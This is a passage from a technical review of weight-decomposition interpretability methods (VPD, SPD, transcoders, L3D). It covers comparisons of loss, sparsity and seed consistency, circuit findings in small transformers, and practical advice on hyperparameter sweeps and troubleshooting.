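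VPD also needs pieces from two matrices to replace one feed-forward layer. If 16 pieces are active in each matrix, the 32 pieces contain 122,880 numbers, five times as many as 16 per-layer latents. Counting active pieces per matrix would make the two methods look equally sparse.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity by counting active pieces per matrix or transcoder layer, active pieces per rebuilt feed-forward layer, and total active parameters. On each measure, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

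But VPD had another advantage. It learns to match the model's final output, which largely determines the loss, while the transcoders had learned to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output too. They did this in three ways:

- Replacing all four layers and passing each layer's errors on to the next.
- Replacing all four layers but giving each transcoder the clean input that the original model would have produced.
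- Replacing one layer at a time.

They then tested the transcoders both in conditions that matched their training and in conditions that did not. The table shows how much the loss rose for the per-layer transcoders.

| Training condition | Test condition | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | Errors passed on | 0.32 at best |
| Errors passed on | Clean inputs | 1.6–2.2 |
| Clean inputs | Clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
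| Clean inputs | Errors passed on | 2.9–3.5 |
| One layer at a time | One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four layers replaced | 0.56–0.99 |

VPD's rise was between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three test conditions, so it no longer beat the transcoders overall. When inputs were clean in both training and testing, a transcoder with 16 active latents per layer reached about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did 3 to 20 times worse when the test conditions changed, while VPD's results stayed about the same.

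Bushnaq and colleagues think the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD is less able to do this because its training masks different random sets of matrices at each step and because its pieces add up to the original weights. A comparison of ranks or capacities should therefore include at least one test condition that differs from training.

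VPD's figures here are oddly high. In the main results, keeping only the pieces with importance above zero in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, and replacing only the feed-forward layers would normally raise it less. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, so their figures should not be combined.

### Consistency across random seeds

If a method finds real parts of the network, we might expect it to find the same ones in every run. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, which set its starting point, and matched pieces between runs as they had when testing merged components.

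| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, matching each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, matching each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, matching the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, matching the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training, either direction | 0.13 |

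The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the method. Training the per-layer transcoders on the final output instead of layer outputs nearly halved their consistency, probably because many different sets of latents can produce the same final output. VPD did slightly better than transcoders trained with the same objective.

VPD's average of 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces is lower because the similarity of two outer products is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by the similarity of their write directions. For example, if two pieces have a similarity of 0.8 in both their read and write directions, their overall similarity is 0.64.

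The average also doesn't show how the similarities vary. It would be 0.28 if 27 per cent of the pieces were identical in both runs and the rest were no more alike than untrained ones, or if every piece had a similarity of about 0.28. Plotting the whole distribution is useful because it would distinguish these cases, and in the first a user could trust the pieces that recur.

Low consistency also weakens one of the checks for feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of pieces from a small run that had more than one match in a larger run, defining a match as a similarity above 0.5 between write directions. The share was 57 per cent for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 per cent for VPD. But a VPD piece with no match also counts as unsplit, and there may be many such pieces if the runs differ a lot. The number of live subcomponents stayed flat in VPD's capacity sweep, which is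 better evidence against feature splitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency between runs matters. A network may have many equally good decompositions, so two runs could differ without either being wrong.

### What SPD found in small transformers

Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a two-layer transformer whose circuit they could predict. Each input was 64 tokens long, with a special token at a random position and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. To do this, the token after the first special token has to attend back to it in layer one, and the final token has to find and copy the right token in layer two.

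Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents for each matrix, although the model is only 16 dimensions wide. SPD used one subcomponent in each of the query and key matrices and in the first layer's value matrix, but 11 in the second layer's value matrix. About five of the 11 were active at the position of the token to be copied. They think this matrix needs a higher rank because it has to carry the identity of that token, which can be any of 128.

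One baseline removed singular components from each matrix, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. SPD needed fewer components than this baseline to match the model's output.

The SPD decomposition had an output error of only about 0.0001, but it did not reproduce every intermediate step. The KL divergence between the original and decomposed attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. This may be because the researchers scored only the prediction at the final token. Most positions in the first layer can attend to the wrong places without affecting that prediction.

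They checked the first step of the circuit more directly. When they removed the position information from the query of the token to be copied, that token's attention to the preceding special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. This supports their interpretation better than the low output error does.

However, a perfect match at every step may not be desirable. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training VPD to match hidden activations reduced the error in those activations from 0.41 to 0.33. They don't normally train it this way, because a perfect match would also reproduce interference noise that has no effect on the output.

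In their GPT-2 small experiment, Christensen and Smith allowed 768 subcomponents per matrix and found 96 active across the two sentences about athletes. Spare subcomponents can be harmful with so little data. Most of the model's weights don't affect its output on the two sentences, so SPD can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, simpler circuit that gives the right answers. The usual sign of this was too many active subcomponents in the last layer while the other layers were very sparse.

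To prevent this, they added tests that replaced only a random selection of layers. In these tests, parts of an invented circuit may be missing, and the remaining parts may clash with the original weights in the other layers. A larger dataset also helps, because an invented circuit would give wrong answers on most other texts.

### VPD's training recipe

Bushnaq and colleagues have released a code library for running VPD and give advice on applying it to other models. They treat the adversarial output error as the most important measure, followed by the number of active pieces. They recommend restarting the search for damaging masks on each test batch. If the search uses more steps, they recommend lowering its learning rate so that the number of steps times the learning rate stays at about 2, such as 20 steps at a rate of 0.1 or 200 steps at 0.01.

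Their main run used these settings:

| Setting | Value | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance penalty | 0.0002 | Needs careful tuning |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to a tenth of that | Needs careful tuning |
| Adversary's learning rate in training | 0.01 | Needs careful tuning |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | Needs some tuning |
| Penalty on weight error | 10,000,000 | Less sensitive |
| Weights on random and adversarial output errors | 0.5 each | Leave fixed |
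| Power p in the importance and frequency penalties | 2.0, falling to 0.4 | Leave fixed |

The penalties raise each importance value to the power p, which decreases during training. An importance of 0.01 contributes 0.0001 when p is 2, but about 0.16 when p is 0.4. Weak values are therefore barely penalized early in training and penalized much more later. This makes training easier at the start, but the number of active pieces keeps falling throughout the run, so two settings should be compared only at the end of equally long runs.

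Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with too many subcomponents and then plotting the average importance of each on a logarithmic scale, which usually shows a sharp drop between the live and dead ones. They find that training works best when the capacity, meaning the total number of subcomponents allowed, is no more than about twice the number of live ones. Their main run allowed nearly four times the number of live ones, but the capacity sweep suggests that this did little harm.

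A recommended check is to compare the number of active subcomponents with the rank of the original matrices. VPD uses about nine subcomponents per matrix at a typical position, compared with a possible rank of 768. The active subcomponents contain 1 to 3 per cent as many numbers as the weights they describe.

L3D's result on the story-writing model looks much less simple by this standard. Its ten active subnetworks could have a combined rank of 250 in each attention matrix, and the original matrices probably have only 256 rows and columns. Even if each subnetwork has a readable label, the active ones together could contain about as much structure as the original matrix.

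Running VPD many times takes a lot of compute. The main run processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as were used to train the original model. The network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Trying four settings with three seeds each would take 12 runs of this size, so it makes sense to rule out bad settings with one seed first.

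### How to run a sweep

A sweep tries a range of settings to see which works best. The following order avoids most of the problems above:

1. Fix the data and the error measure. Use held-out data and the same kind of ablation for every run. For adversarial errors, also keep the number of search steps the same.
2. Do one run with spare capacity and count the live pieces. Set the capacity to about twice that number for the remaining runs.
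3. Change one setting at a time. When testing capacity with a top-k rule, keep the number of active pieces fixed, not the fraction.
4. Compare the errors at equal numbers of active parameters.
5. Repeat the best settings with several random seeds.
6. Test ablations that training did not use, and change the weights to check what individual pieces do.
7. Interpret a random sample of pieces from each of the best settings.

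Changing only the rank also changes the number of active parameters, which seems to make steps 3 and 4 incompatible. The solution is to try several active numbers at each rank and plot the error against the number of active parameters:

active parameters = L0 × r × (d₁ + d₂)

For a 768-by-768 matrix, 16 active components of rank one, eight of rank two and two of rank eight all contain 24,576 numbers. If rank eight still has a lower error at this parameter count, the higher rank itself helps. If the error curves coincide, the improvement came from using more parameters, and the choice of rank can depend on which components are easier to interpret.

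Users can make this comparison directly with L3D, where they set the rank. With SPD and VPD, they would instead vary the importance penalty, and could then compare separate pieces with merged ones.

Differences between seeds indicate how large an improvement must be to matter. If the error at one rank varies from 0.22 to 0.26 between seeds, a rank that reaches 0.21 on a single run is not clearly better. A sensible choice is the simplest setting whose average error is within this variation of the lowest average.

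For step 7, the person or AI judging the components should not know which setting they came from. The sample also needs to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If 24 out of 30 sampled components are interpretable, the true share could plausibly be from 63 to 90 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 per cent.

The method of choosing which subcomponents to check also matters. In the VPD decomposition, the average live subcomponent is in use at only 2 per cent of positions, but a few are in use almost everywhere. A random sample of live subcomponents will therefore contain mostly rarely used ones, while an explanation of a single prediction will include many commonly used ones. It is best to take one sample from all the live subcomponents and another from those in use at randomly chosen positions.

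### Common problems

Several of these symptoms have more than one possible cause, so it is worth changing one setting and checking the result before changing another.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High error with a top-k rule, few dead pieces | Too few active pieces, or too little capacity | Raise the active number first, then the capacity |
| High error with a top-k rule, many dead pieces | Training no longer reaches the dead pieces | Add a training term that revives them |
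| Low error, many dead pieces | Spare capacity | Reduce the capacity to save memory |
| Importance values rarely reach 1, and output error is high | Importance penalty too strong | Lower it |
| The active number is close to the rank of the matrix | Importance penalty too weak, or the matrix needs its full rank | Raise the penalty, and check whether the same pieces are always active together |
| Few pieces, each with several unrelated uses | Frequency penalty too weak | Raise it, and lower the importance penalty if too few pieces stay active |
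| High error even with every piece switched on | Penalty on weight error too weak | Raise it tenfold |
| Low error with random masks, high error with adversarial ones | Faults that random masks miss | Use more adversarial steps in training, with a lower adversarial learning rate |
| Low error only under the conditions used in training | The pieces compensate for each other's errors | Train with more varied ablations |
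| Many active pieces in the last layer, very few elsewhere | An invented circuit, especially with little data | Use more data, and replace random selections of layers in training |
| Pieces that look like noise but are always active together | One component of higher rank | Merge them |
| Different pieces with each seed, but similar errors | Several equally good decompositions | Rely mainly on the pieces that recur, and test them by ablation |
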